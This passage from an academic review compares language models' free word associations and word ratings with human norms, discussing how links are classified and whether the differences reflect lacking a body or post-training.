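The researchers concluded from reading the answers that the models mostly gave paradigmatic responses, often synonyms. For *dangerous*, the models' answers included *risky* and *hazardous*, while people's included *man* and *dog*. People also made rhymes and allusions. One person answered *truth* with a rhyming phrase that means "no diaper", and another answered *winner* with the title of an Abba song. But the norms contain about 60 human answers per cue and each model gave only three, so the models had far fewer chances to give an unusual one.

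The models almost never gave antonyms, which are common in human associations. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is why the models' answers were more emotional than people's. On a scale from 0 for very negative to 1 for very positive, the average answer to a negative cue was 0.37 for people and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the models. For positive cues, it was 0.73 for people and 0.78 for Claude and Llama, but only 0.71 for GaMS. An antonym usually has the opposite emotional tone from its cue, so it would pull the human averages towards the middle. Recalculating the human averages without antonyms would test this explanation.

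*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) used chains of associations instead of single cues. Eight models started from words such as *candle* or *toaster* and produced chains of twenty words, each associated with the one before. The human chains came from an earlier study of American adults and professional actors. Most links were syntagmatic for both people and models, but people made more links of other kinds than the models did, including links by sound. One actor went from *tussle* to *tout*, *flout*, *flounce*, *bounce*, *bunny* and *funny*.

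| | Vintar and Javoršek | Qiu and Hu |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | 40 emotional Slovene words, including verbs and adjectives | Six English nouns |
| Answers | Three to each cue | Chains of twenty words |
| Extra instructions to models | None about the kind of link | Explain every link and avoid proper nouns |
| Method of classification | Reading the answers, without a count | Labels from another model, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
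| Most common links in models | Paradigmatic | Syntagmatic |

Any of these differences could affect the result, but the classification may matter most. One of GPT-4.1's chains begins *toaster*, *appliance*, *kitchen*, *cooking*, *heat*, *fire*, *wood*, *tree*. DeepSeek labelled 12 of the chain's 19 links syntagmatic, including those from *appliance* to *kitchen* and from *heat* to *fire*. Vintar and Javoršek describe an older rule from the psychologist Herbert Clark, which counts a response as paradigmatic if it is in the same word class as the cue. All twenty words in the chain can be nouns, so under Clark's rule every link would be paradigmatic.

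The studies' claims about people conflict in the same way. Clark held that people give far more paradigmatic responses than syntagmatic ones, while Qiu and Hu found the opposite. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the task and the coding. In an earlier study, Brglez, Vintar and Žagar classified answers from older models that they had fine-tuned on examples from the norms. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, they found that the models gave many more unconnected answers than people did, but that the mix of relations was similar among the answers that made sense.

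Qiu and Hu asked the models, but not the human participants, to explain every link, and used the explanations to help label the links. This instruction may have discouraged the models from giving rhymes, since "it sounds similar" is an odd explanation to volunteer. To compare people and models fairly, a researcher would need to give both the same instructions and have several people classify the links without knowing whether each answer came from a person or a model.

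Even an identical mix of responses would not show that people and models produce them in the same way. A model could learn both kinds of link from text, because *dog* and *cat* occur in similar sentences, while *dog* and *bark* often occur in the same one. Average scores can also match when the spread of scores differs. Qiu and Hu measured how far each chain of associations moved in meaning, and four leading models averaged about the same as ordinary American adults. But human scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, while the models never scored below 0.69.

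### Lack of a body or effects of training

When models' associations differ from people's, researchers often point out that models have no bodies. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the lack of sensory experience may explain why models' associations are less varied than people's, but they did not test this.

The best evidence that models can agree with human norms without human-like cognition comes from ratings of words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González Saiz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings with two sets of human norms covering thirteen properties of words. The models agreed with people considerably better on properties such as emotional tone, familiarity and concreteness than on how strongly words relate to sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.

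A lack of bodily experience would explain this result well, but other explanations are possible. Most words have little to do with taste or smell, so ratings for these senses may vary less, which would lower the correlations. People may also write less about such sensations than about whether things are pleasant. Since the study used ratings, its result may not apply to free association.

A lack of bodily experience explains less convincingly why models give so few different answers. Post-training greatly reduced the variety of the OLMo models' answers when they named members of a category. The models had no bodies before or after it, so bodily experience can't explain the change. Many of the unusual human answers in the Slovene study also have little to do with sensation. Someone who answers *shot* with *Sarajevo* is probably thinking of the siege, which a model can read about.

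Models also don't seem to avoid words for physical things. In Qiu and Hu's chains, they used more concrete words than people did at every step. But a word can be concrete without reflecting sensory experience. For example, *appliance* names something people can touch, but it hardly describes the feel of a toaster.

Three comparisons could separate the effect of having no body from the effect of post-training:

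| Comparison | Expected if the cause is a lack of bodily experience | Expected if the cause is post-training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before and after post-training | It differs from people from the start | The difference appears or grows during post-training |
| Cues about taste, smell or touch and other cues | A larger difference for the sensory cues | A similar difference for both |
| Models trained on text alone and on text with images and sound | A smaller difference with images and sound | No change if post-training is the same |

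A fair comparison would need sensory and other cues that are equally common and draw equally varied answers from people. The models should also have the same entropy, which a researcher can set by adjusting the temperature. Otherwise a general loss of variety could look like a lack of sensory knowledge. Pictures and sounds are a poor substitute for a body, so the bodily explanation could still be right even if models did not improve with them.

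People blind from birth would be another useful comparison. If missing visual experience changes associations, their answers to cues about colour and light should differ from those of sighted people, perhaps in the same way as a model's do. If they answered much as sighted people do, language alone would seem to be enough to produce those associations.

### Why differences prove little either

Xiao and colleagues conclude from the models' lower diversity and different network structure that human and machine cognition are fundamentally different. They may be right, but this inference needs as much scrutiny as the argument from similarity, because it assumes that a system with human-like memory would not have given such different answers.

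People often give different answers in association tests, and their overlap is usually below half. Vintar and Javoršek cite research by Fitzpatrick in which adult native speakers varied widely in the kinds of response they preferred. Someone who mostly gives synonyms has an unusual style, but nobody would conclude that they have a non-human memory. If a human-like system would fail a certain test 60% of the time and other systems would fail it 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a failure should lower the odds that a model is human-like by only a quarter.

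Two systems could also store the same associations and retrieve them differently. A low sampling temperature makes a model's weaker associations appear less often in its responses without removing them from the model, and a prompt that requires explanations may suppress rhymes that the model could otherwise produce.

The models in the Slovene study may have learned to link antonyms but left them out because of the wording of the question, their post-training or the limit of three answers. In the South Florida norms, about three quarters of people answered *good* with *bad*, and a similar share answered *bad* with *good*. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that antonyms often occur in the same sentence, which gives models many chances to learn the connection. In a study that Conde and colleagues describe, GPT-4 consistently rated antonyms as more similar than people did, which suggests that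 it links them strongly.

Conde and colleagues suggest that systematic errors like GPT-4's may indicate that a model judges words differently from people. Such errors are more informative than a low overlap because they form a specific pattern that researchers can try to explain. However, a person who took "similar" to mean "related" would make the same mistake with *hot* and *cold*. A researcher could test whether GPT-4 has this misunderstanding by explaining the distinction with examples, repeating the ratings, and checking whether the error disappears for other antonyms.
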